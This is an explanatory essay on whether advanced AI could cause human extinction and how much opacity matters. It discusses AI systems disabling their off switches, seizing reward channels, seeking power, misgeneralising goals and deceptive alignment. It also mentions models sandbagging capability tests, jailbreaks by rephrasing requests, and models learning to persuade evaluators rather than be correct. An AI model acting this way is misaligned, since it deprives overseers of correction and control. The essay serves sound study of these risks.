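# Could advanced AI cause human extinction, and does the danger come from its opacity?

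## The question and the terms it needs

Human extinction from artificial intelligence is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems, or people using them, cause the death of every human. Founders of computing, including Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, already worried that machines might escape human control. Experts disagree widely about how seriously to take this worry. Some think extinction is plausible, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would detect dangerous behaviour first.

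People who do take the danger seriously also disagree about where it comes from. Nobody can explain in detail how a modern AI system arrives at its answers. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, wrote that many of the risks of AI are "ultimately consequences of this opacity". Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and he was arguing for interpretability, the research that tries to work out what a trained network is computing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, expects much less from it. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, also from 2025, the prospects for a safe superintelligence would be "grim" even with effective interpretability tools in reach. (A superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task.)

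Amodei and MIRI's researchers are closer than the two phrases suggest. Amodei attributed "many" risks to opacity, not all, and MIRI's researchers count opacity among their reasons for pessimism. They disagree about how much danger would remain if people could see inside AI systems.

### What a neural network is

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very long calculations that turn numbers into other numbers. The input numbers represent text or pictures, and the output numbers can represent, for example, how likely each word is to come next. The calculation runs through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple fixed function (a common one turns anything below zero into zero). A neuron with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂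 + … + b), where f is the fixed function, the w's are the weights, and b is one more adjustable number.

Training sets a network's weights, so nobody has to choose them by hand. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its output is w times the input. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and the weight starts at 1. The output is then 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16. Calculus shows that the slope of the squared error with respect to the weight is −16, which means that increasing the weight slightly will reduce the error. The training program multiplies the slope by a small step size, say 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight, which moves it from 1 to 2.6. The output is now 5.2. Another step takes the weight to 2.92 and the output to 5.84, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3. This procedure is called gradient descent, and in a large network it adjusts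 all the weights at once.

A language model gets its weights in two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous quantity of text and adjust the weights so that it predicts each next word better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, often by reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, people or an automatic checker score them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Programmers do not write down how to summarise a contract or find a bug at either stage.

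In the one-weight network, anyone can see from the final number that it triples its input. A leading model has billions or trillions of weights. Its developers can print every one and follow every multiplication, which is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain, but this helps surprisingly little in understanding the model. The network spreads what it has learned across many neurons, and it holds more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared developing them to gardening, since a person can plant, water and weed a tomato without knowing how the plant works.

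*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes understanding a neural network in practical terms, as knowing its mechanism well enough to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical end such as controlling it. Researchers have managed this for some very small networks. One of them had learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 on a twelve-hour clock makes 2. A person would add the numbers and take away 12. The network instead used sines and cosines to turn each number into a rotation around a circle, then combined the rotations. Researchers discovered this method only after training, by taking the network apart.

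Opacity means that people cannot tell from a system's internals how it reaches its outputs or what it is aiming at. It comes in degrees, and research can reduce it but has not eliminated it. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem. Researchers at the top AI labs who work on this question flatly rejected the claim, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a web page that accompanies a book on AI and extinction.

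### What "black-box methods" bundles together

Critics of current AI often blame "black-box methods", which build AI by adjusting a network until its behaviour scores well, without anyone designing the resulting mechanism. The phrase conflates three facts about such systems.

One is that developers set the goal indirectly. They may want a truthful and helpful assistant, but a training program can only use a score, and training strengthens whatever raised the score. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page from the same book's website, says that gradient descent does not amplify "whatever the programmer happens to want". Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. Nobody had asked for more convincing answers, but they earned higher scores. Researchers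 call a system misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers intended.

Opacity means that people cannot read the mechanism inside an AI system. Interpretability methods exist, but Bengio and colleagues warn that they rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them wrongly.

Finally, developers cannot reliably predict what a network will do in untested situations. Researchers have bypassed a model's safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. Some models also score lower than they could on a test of dangerous abilities when told in the prompt that a high score will lead to restrictions, so the test is a poor guide to their later behavior.

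In large language models all of these occur together, which is presumably why one phrase covers them. In other systems, one can occur without the others. Before anyone had worked out how the clock-arithmetic network functioned, it was unreadable but easy to predict, since anybody could check its answers against a table. The programmers of an older, hand-written chess program can read every line of it, but they can't say what it will play in a difficult position, because if they could, they would play as well as it does.

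A system can also have its goal set indirectly and still be readable. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm fits to data, so its makers steer it by a score, much as they would a network. Sharkey and colleagues mention image networks that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. The networks picked up this habit from the photographs, and their opacity kept people from noticing it. A decision tree could pick up the same habit from the same photographs, but somebody reading the tree would find the question about fingers and remove it.

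### Capability and goal-directedness

Capability is how well a system can bring about results in the world across many kinds of task. Goal-directedness is the tendency to keep steering towards an outcome and to change plans when something is in the way. MIRI illustrates it with Stockfish, the top chess program. If an opponent blocks its plan, Stockfish switches to another, and it keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does. The term describes a pattern in what the system does and doesn't imply feelings or desires.

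Stockfish has a goal but very little capability in this broad sense, because it can do nothing except play chess. Systems that predict the shapes of proteins solve a problem that people cannot solve unaided, but they stop there and don't look for another route when they meet an obstacle. Capability and goal-directedness are therefore easy to separate in narrow systems, but whether they can be separated in a superintelligence is disputed. MIRI holds that goal-directedness is "very close to necessary" at that level, because a system must persist and re-plan to complete a long task in an unpredictable world. If that is right, nobody can build the most useful kind of AI without making it goal-directed.

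Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for AI to escape human control: the capabilities to undermine that control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system access to important resources, such as computing infrastructure, money or power grids. They say explicitly that capability alone is not enough.

### Extinction and its neighbours

Extinction here means the death of every human being. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of people would leave around 80 million alive and would not count. Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, and it may or may not end in extinction. Chimpanzees are in a roughly similar position, since they are alive but cannot control whether their forests stay standing. Existential catastrophe is the widest category and includes extinction and any equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Work on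 AI and existential safety usually concerns this wide category. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines its subject as risks whose moral significance is comparable to, or greater than, that of extinction.

Published estimates mix these meanings. MIRI quotes two from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. One is a 10 per cent chance that AI will "wipe out humanity" in the next 20 years, and the other is a risk "of the existential threat" above 50 per cent. He may have changed his mind, but the figures need not conflict, because the larger one has no time limit and may cover outcomes that people survive.

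Someone who shows that AI could take control has shown how it could disempower humanity. To show that it could cause extinction, they must also explain why a system in control would kill everyone, or let everyone die, when it could leave some people alone.

### Changing one factor at a time

One way to find out what the danger depends on is to change one factor in the argument that AI could cause extinction, hold the others fixed, and check whether the argument still holds. A factor can play several roles, as a house fire shows. Oxygen is a necessary cause, since nothing burns without it, but oxygen alone does not start a fire. A sufficient cause would guarantee a fire whatever else was true. A single factor is seldom sufficient, and a fire needs oxygen, fuel and a spark together. Wind is a contributing cause because it makes the fire more likely to spread, though the house could burn without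 it. Smoke is a side effect, since it accompanies nearly every fire but removing it would not put the fire out.

Opacity could play any of these parts:

- If it is necessary, a system with a readable mechanism and a known goal poses no threat of extinction, however capable it is.
- If it is sufficient, every opaque system is a threat, including one that only predicts protein shapes.
- If it contributes, it raises the odds, perhaps by hiding faults that people would otherwise fix, as with the fishermen's fingers.
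- If it is a side effect, training produces both the unreadable mechanism and the unchosen goal, and reading the mechanism would leave the goal where it was.

The last two can both be true. Smoke does not cause the fire, but it does stop people finding the door.

This test can only examine arguments, because no AI system has caused an extinction that anyone could study. If an argument fails without a factor, then that argument needs the factor, but a different argument might not. Some factors may also be impossible to vary separately, as MIRI believes of goals and very high capability. A fair comparison between opaque and readable systems changes only what people can see. Being able to find a bad goal in a system doesn't mean that people can remove it, or persuade a rival company not to run a similar system.

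The cases below combine the factors in different ways. In one case, people can partly read a system's chain of thought, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer or action. "Assumed" marks a capability that a case supposes for the sake of argument.

| Case | Goal set indirectly | Mechanism unreadable | Behaviour hard to predict | Goal-directed | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
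| A machine with readable code and a goal its designers wrote down | No | No | In its details | Yes | High (assumed) |
| A game-playing network that learned to head for the coin's usual place, not the coin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within its game | Low |
| A trained agent whose chain of thought people can read | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Rising |
| A trained system that predicts or answers and does nothing else | No goal to set | Yes | Partly | No | High (assumed) |
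| People who use AI to kill, or who hand it one decision after another | Either | Either | Yes | People may supply the goals | High (assumed) |

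## A machine with readable code and a known goal

The argument that AI could cause extinction is older than today's opaque systems. Its early proponents mostly imagined a machine that has an explicit goal, compares the available actions, and takes the one that best serves the goal. Most of their reasons for fearing such a machine would apply even if people could read every line of its code.

### Wiener and the problem of speed

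*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) discussed the checkers programs that IBM had developed. The simplest kind of game-playing program gave a weight to each of several features of a position, such as the pieces gained or lost and their freedom to move, and picked the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviewed past games and adjusted its weights to match those associated with wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. The program was easy to interpret by today's standards, since every weight belonged to a named feature.

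Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build. He still expected trouble, because that understanding is little help if the machine acts in seconds and the analysis takes months. In one of his examples, a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises production. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped the machines six months earlier. He knows the program's goal and could have read its code at any time in those six months.

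Wiener's other example comes closer to extinction. He thought learning machines might well end up deciding when to press the button in a "push-button war". They would have to learn from war games, because humanity would probably be gone before they had enough experience of real wars of that kind. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine could win by those rules and destroy the country.

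Wiener's writing gives imperfect support to the view that readable machines are dangerous, because he also complained that automatic programming leaves designers without an "effective understanding" of how a machine reaches its conclusions. That sounds like a complaint about opacity, but he meant understanding that arrives in time to act on. A complete record of a machine's reasoning would not meet his standard if it took a year to read and the machine had acted within a second. Slowing the machine down would meet it, but would sacrifice the speed that made people want the machine. He advised making sure, before starting a machine too fast to interrupt, that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

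### Why intelligence would not correct the goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a 2012 paper and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that intelligence and goals are independent, so an agent with any level of intelligence could have more or less any goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, a machine clever enough to be dangerous might not see that making endless bottles is pointless. Gallow summarises the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence*, writing that an AI could be as intelligent as you wish and its only goal could still be to make paperclips, or to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron.

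The thesis is easiest to see in a program that keeps its goal in a separate piece of code. A chess program has one part that searches through possible moves and another that scores the results. If a programmer changes the scoring so that getting checkmated counts as a win, the program will search for ways to lose just as effectively as it searched for ways to win. A faster computer will make it better at losing but will not change its goal back to winning.

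The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, though people sometimes read more into it. A possible combination may still be very unlikely. Gallow points out that a system trained for a particular task is more likely to end up with that task as its goal than with some random one. If the thesis is true, it is also somewhat reassuring about a machine whose designers write the goal themselves, because intelligence would no more spoil a good goal than improve a bad one.

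### From almost any goal to the same means

In *The basic AI drives*, the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that even a robot whose only goal is to play chess would be dangerous without careful safeguards. It would resist shutdown, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because each of these would help it play more and better chess.

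Bostrom turned this into a general claim, instrumental convergence, which says that very different goals give reason to seek the same means. The argument from there to extinction has six steps:

1. A system has a goal that depends on what happens in the world, and it picks actions by how much they advance the goal.
2. Some means help with nearly every such goal. A system will usually achieve more if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, and has more energy, money and information.
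3. The system therefore pursues these means whenever they bring in more than they cost.
4. People can take the means away, by switching the system off, rewriting its goal or using the energy themselves.
5. A sufficiently capable system therefore does better if it ends people's ability to interfere, which is disempowerment.
6. If killing people, or using up what they need to live, serves the goal better than leaving them alone, the system does that too.

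None of the six steps depends on whether anyone can read the system. They depend on goal-directedness from the first step and on capability from the fifth. Only the sixth step is about extinction, and it needs its own support. Bostrom imagined a system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It could use unlimited hardware, people might get in its way, and their bodies contain material it could put to other uses. This explains why such a system would have no reason to spare anyone. Whether killing everyone would be worthwhile for its goal depends on the resources and risks involved, as all of these steps do.

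### The off switch as a sum

Suppose a machine has one task and scores 1 if it finishes and 0 if it doesn't. There is a probability of 0.1 that someone will switch it off first. If the machine leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. If it disables the switch, and the time and effort this takes lower its score by 0.01, its expected score is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, so a machine that picks the action with the higher expected score will disable the switch.

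In general, a machine does better by disabling its off switch whenever doing so loses less value than the probability of shutdown multiplied by the value of the task. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the point as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This applies even if the task is making tea and the machine has no survival instinct or dislike of people.

The sum also shows that the danger depends on capability. Suppose that an attempt to disable the switch can fail, and that failure leads to certain shutdown. The attempt now scores its probability of success minus 0.01, so it beats the 0.90 for leaving the switch alone only if it succeeds more than 91 per cent of the time. A less capable machine with the same goal would leave the switch alone and look safe, but it could become dangerous by becoming more capable, without any change in its goal.

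An obvious repair is to give the machine credit, s, for shutting down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists what a solution has to achieve. People must be able to turn the machine off safely, the machine must neither block the shutdown mechanism nor trigger it, and it must still do its job well the rest of the time. With the credit, leaving the switch alone scores 0.9 + 0.1s, which beats 0.99 once s is above 0.9. But if s is above 1, the machine scores highest by switching itself off immediately. So the credit has to lie between 0.9 and 1, and if disabling the switch doesn't lower the machine's score, the range shrinks to exactly 1, where the machine is indifferent between all its options. The right credit also changes whenever the value of the task does. Nate Soares and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2015 when they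 tried to design a goal that would let people switch an agent off. At best, they could make the agent indifferent.

### A machine that is unsure of its goal

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) changed a different part of the problem by giving the robot the aim of doing what is best for a human but leaving it uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which scores 0. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

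Suppose the robot puts a probability of 0.9 on the action being worth 1 to the human, and 0.1 on its being worth −2. Acting at once has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the human always judges correctly, waiting for the human to decide scores 0.9, because the human permits the good action and stops the bad one. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. In the earlier calculation, shutdown could only lower the robot's score, but here the human's decision to switch it off is evidence that the action would be a mistake, and shutdown prevents that mistake.

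Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds in general for a perfectly rational human. The robot never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The size of the gain is whichever is smaller of two quantities:

- the probability that the action is good, times its average value when it is good;
- the probability that the action is bad, times its average harm when it is bad.

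In the example these are 0.9 and 0.2, so waiting beats the next best option by 0.2.

The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong call 10 per cent of the time, waiting scores 0.79, which is still better than 0.7. At 20 per cent it scores 0.68, so the robot should bypass the human. This assumption about errors is harsher than the paper's model, in which the human mostly errs when little is at stake. If the robot is certain it knows what the human wants, it should wait only for a human who never errs. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is quite sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so nobody would want the car to let the toddler switch it off.

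The machine in the earlier calculation was dangerous partly because it was certain of its goal. A machine with some doubt has a reason to accept correction, but that reason fades as it learns what people want. Later work found further limits. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original paper's assumptions about the robot's beliefs and human error as typically unrealistic, and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human can see the whole situation. A rational AI then always defers to a human who is better informed than it is, and never to one who is worse informed. This is discouraging because a superintelligence would usually know more than its supervisors.

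### AIXI, an agent that fits on one line

The machines so far have been sketches. For a fully specified one, the usual example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. At each step k it takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r, which is just a number. It chooses its action by this rule, where m is the last step it plans for:

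aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a computer program that could be generating everything the agent experiences, and U is the computer that runs it. AIXI considers every program whose output matches what the agent has seen so far, and gives a program of length ℓ(q) bits the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)). A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program gets half that, so simpler explanations count for more. The middle of the formula adds up the rewards from now until step m. The alternating max and Σ signs on the left mean that the agent averages over what might happen and assumes it will make the best choice at every later step.

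Nobody can run AIXI, because no computer could finish the last sum, which ranges over infinitely many programs. It is still useful here because its goal is explicit. AIXI maximises the total of the numbers that arrive on its reward channel. The designers presumably meant those numbers to stand for something, such as a well-run factory, but the factory doesn't appear in the formula.

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne built an extinction argument on this gap in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagined a box that displays a number showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits equally well with the reward being the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test this by holding a piece of paper with a high number on it in front of the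 camera. If the reward goes up, the reward depends on what the camera sees, and the agent's best plan is to control the camera and keep everyone else away from it. Because some small chance of interference always remains, the agent always has a use for more energy and more defences, and eventually it competes with people for what they need to grow food.

The argument rests on six assumptions. The first three are that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as a human, that it plans rationally under uncertainty, including about when an experiment is worth running, and that it has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended. The fourth is that the agent loses little by running the experiment. The fifth is that if no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, such as taking control of the reward, an agent with enough actions can probably manage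 it. The sixth is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a contest it can win.

The last two assumptions are the main ones needed to conclude that an agent that tampers with a camera would end up killing people, and they assume a great deal of capability. Designers have the most control over the assumption about bias. This particular argument wouldn't apply to an agent whose code specifies what to value in the world, because the agent wouldn't have to infer that from a reward channel, though somebody would have to write that code. Cohen and his coauthors also thought that agents that imitate people, or that plan only a short way ahead, might avoid the problem. None of the six assumptions involves opacity, and if anything, the argument is easier to make because the formula can be read.

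### Counting end states

The off-switch calculation covers one machine with one task. Instrumental convergence is supposed to hold for most goals, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

Suppose an agent can end up in one of four states, A, B, C or D, and will stay there permanently. It can go directly to A, but it must pass through a hub to reach B, C or D. Each end state gets a random reward, drawn independently from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best route goes through the hub in 3 cases out of 4. With rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, 18 of the 24 possible assignments put the 4 behind the hub, and the proportion is the same for any four different values. If A represents shutdown and the other states represent things that a running machine can do, avoiding shutdown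 is the best choice under most goals.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many possible goals, of how well an agent starting there could do. In symbols,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V* is the total reward that the best plan collects from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s already, E is the average over goals, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much later rewards count. The fraction at the front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards are uniformly random between 0 and 1, the power of A is 1/2, the average of one draw. The power of the hub is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

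Their theorems extend this to much larger environments. In the video game Pac-Man, a ghost's touch leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other states reachable, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's real score. The result isn't true by definition, since Turner and colleagues also give an environment in which the action that leads to more power is the best choice for only a third of goals and a detour for the rest.

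The theorems describe perfect plans in simplified environments. Turner and colleagues write that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI will seek power, and they only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also note that designers try to choose good rewards, so real goals are not chosen at random.

Three philosophers have since examined how strong the argument is. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the counting. Suppose designers replace state A with a large set of states, which he calls Dreamland, in which the machine idles harmlessly, for example by counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and there are three others, the best reward lies in Dreamland in 10 cases out of 13. By the same reasoning as before, we should now expect most agents to choose Dreamland. Either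 the danger has a very easy solution, or an intelligent agent would see that ten kinds of idling are much like one. In the second case, we could never have learned much about what agents will do by counting the states on each side.

This objection seems right, and it weakens any inference from "most possible goals" to "most AI systems we might build". It doesn't affect the off-switch calculation, which compares two options for one particular goal without counting possible goals.

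Thorstad's other objection does apply to this calculation. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent, that the agent will pursue power, and, much stronger, that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may likewise reject a way of achieving one because it would do too much harm to another. A machine whose only goal is bottles has no other goal to weigh against that one, so it matters a lot whether the designers wrote in any others.

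Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random, and asks which choices they would favour. In a one-off decision between two actions, they are equally likely to favour either. With more options and longer plans, he finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or gaining resources, and concludes that the three biases "at best weakly support" the prediction of catastrophe. His result differs from Turner's partly because he lets agents care about how an outcome comes about. A machine that wants to calculate pi, for example, might not want to conquer the world first, because that would take time away from calculating. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the bias towards keeping one's desires.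 In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because once an agent drops a goal, it no longer has that goal to fail at pursuing.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He treats power as the range of outcomes that an agent can bring about, including the probabilities it can give them, and proves that randomly chosen goals do favour more of it when one option offers everything another does and more besides. Real choices are rarely so clean. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between two abilities:

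| Ability | Score if three outcomes are fine (1) and one is terrible (0) | Score if one outcome is wonderful (1) and three are worthless (0) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each | 5/6 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the ability to rule something out, and one that is hard to please prefers the boost. An observer therefore can't predict which ability an agent will choose without knowing something about its goal.

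Tarsney says the difficulty shrinks if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything is useful for almost any goal. Instrumental convergence would then predict a lot about a superintelligence that could realistically take over, but rather little about an AI system that is one of many in a world where grabbing power is risky. This fits the off-switch calculation, in which the attempt was worthwhile only for a machine that was likely to succeed. Tarsney adds that power need not come at others' expense. If several friends order a pizza and each would happily accept any other's suggestion, they all have complete power over the toppings, and conflict begins only when they want different pizzas and won't give way.

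All three critics discuss agents whose goals nobody knows, and the random draw represents that ignorance. The designers of a readable machine know its goal because they wrote it, so they can ask what the best way to achieve it would be.

### Why a readable program can still surprise people

That question can be very hard to answer, even when we know the machine's code and goal. Stockfish, the chess program that MIRI uses to illustrate goal-directedness, is free software that anyone can download and read. Until 2020 it judged positions entirely by rules that people had written. Newer versions use a small neural network, so the older ones are the better example. Stockfish's goal is to win at chess. It tries a move, then each reply, then each reply to that, scores the positions at the end, and works backwards on the assumption that both sides choose what is best for them.

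This search is too large for a reader of the code to know the next move. A computer that examines ten million positions a second gets through 600 million in a minute, and a person who checked one position a second without sleeping would need 19 years to check the same positions. This is Wiener's problem again, because people can inspect any step but don't have time to inspect them all.

People can predict the result of a game against Stockfish much better than its moves. Anyone who plays it can be nearly certain of losing, without knowing how. With a machine that acts in the world, predicting the moves would matter more. If its goal conflicted with what people need, they would know roughly what outcome to expect but not which steps to guard against.

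The only way to learn the program's moves in advance is to run a second copy under the same conditions and watch what it does. This works in chess because the rules are fixed and the board contains everything that matters. The behavior of a machine that deals with markets, laboratories and governments would depend on how they responded, so a test would be only as accurate as the designers' simulation of them.

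### What readability would still buy

The six steps apply equally to a readable machine and an opaque one if both are already running and have the same goal, capability and access to the world. The argument that AI could cause extinction therefore doesn't depend on opacity, although it does require a very capable machine whose goal leaves out something important.

The two machines differ greatly before launch. Tarsney's reconstruction of the case for catastrophe includes the premise that developers can't be very confident, before they deploy an agent, that they have removed its undesirable tendencies. Readable code directly undermines that premise. Designers can read the goal and see that it mentions bottles but not customers. They can check whether the machine gives any weight to human welfare, and whether it treats a shutdown as information or as a loss. They can correct these things while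 the machine is still off and can't resist. They could also try to prove things about the code, as people who work on formally verified AI hope to do. Designers currently can't do any of this with a trained network, because nobody wrote its goal down.

How useful this is depends on whether people would recognise a bad goal. The bottle factory's owner read his goal and thought it was fine. In a similar example from Russell, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours to have more patients for its trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, whether it would consider doing this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do, but it suggests a trade-off. GPT-4o is opaque, yet it filled in what the instruction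 left out, whereas a goal short enough for people to read and check will contain only what they thought to include.

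## A trained network that learns a goal nobody chose

Developers specify a reward when they train a network, but training determines the network's goal, if it has one. That goal can be wrong even when the reward describes exactly what the developers want. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their networks could only play simple video games, so they were not dangerous, but the researchers could vary the training and see which changes affected the goal a network learned.

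### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a figure starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only thing that earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, showing it only the pixels on the screen. The coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the trained agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

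In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a simple program that only moves or jumps to the right. That program often succeeds because the coin often lies on its way. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from being better at avoiding monsters. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and jumped up and down there indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

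The agent could still play the game. Langosco and colleagues call its failure goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong end. Their formal definition compares how probable an agent's path is if it was pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the agent was only following fixed reactions. An agent has misgeneralised if it scores badly and the goal explanation fits better. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that an agent was goal-directed when its path led to where the goal used to be, and a probability of about 0.07 when it had simply lost its way.

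### How a correct reward produced a wrong goal

The reward in CoinRun was correct, since agents earned it only for reaching the coin. But on the training levels, an agent that went for the coin and one that went for the right-hand end earned the same points. Gradient descent adjusts the weights according to the score, and the score didn't distinguish between the two behaviors. The network learned whichever was easier to learn, which was apparently going right.

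When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often, though the added incentive was small. Suppose an agent always goes right, plays perfectly otherwise, and picks up half of the moved coins by accident. By a rough calculation, it averages 10 × (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 9.9 points, about 1 per cent less than the 10 points for an agent that goes for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level also helped. Agents trained that way could find coins anywhere.

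The problem was harder to fix in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Agents that had always found the cheese in the top right corner kept going there when it was moved. When the researchers varied its position during training within a small area near the corner, the agents still relied on the location. They stopped relying on it only once the area was quite large.

In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, although nothing in its training had settled whether the goal was the colour or the shape. In a further game, agents learned to collect keys even when they didn't need them. They earned points by opening chests with keys, and chests were plentiful during training. When keys were plentiful instead, the agents went out of their way to collect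 all of them before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

### The argument about learned goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had described a more worrying version of this problem two years earlier. Training searches through possible networks for one that scores well. On some tasks, a network may score well by running its own search, predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. It needs a criterion for "best", but no programmer supplies one. Training keeps whichever criterion led to good scores.

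Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*). Its criterion only has to agree with the reward in the situations that came up in training. After training, the reward no longer influences the network, which acts on its own criterion. If all the doors in training were red, a network trained to find doors may have learned to look for red things instead. In a building with blue doors and red furniture, it would navigate expertly to the furniture.

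Their other example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans make plans to reach their own goals, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues present this only as an evocative analogy, which seems right because evolution differs from gradient descent in many ways.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also distinguishes outer alignment, the match between the reward and what people want, from inner alignment, the match between the reward and what the network ends up pursuing. Wiener's bottle factory failed at outer alignment. CoinRun looks like an inner alignment failure, but it is weaker evidence for the 2019 paper's argument than it might seem, because an agent can run to the right out of habit, with no internal search or criterion. Langosco and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a mesa-optimiser.

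The most alarming possibility in the 2019 paper is deceptive alignment. A network that understood its training well enough could work out what was being rewarded and score highly as a means to some other goal. It would look exactly like a network that had learned the right goal. The CoinRun agents were not capable of this.

### Would a readable network have gone right?

Opacity did not cause the CoinRun network to learn the wrong goal. The training program used only pixels and points, so the network would have been the same even if someone had owned a perfect tool for reading it and first used it the day after training ended.

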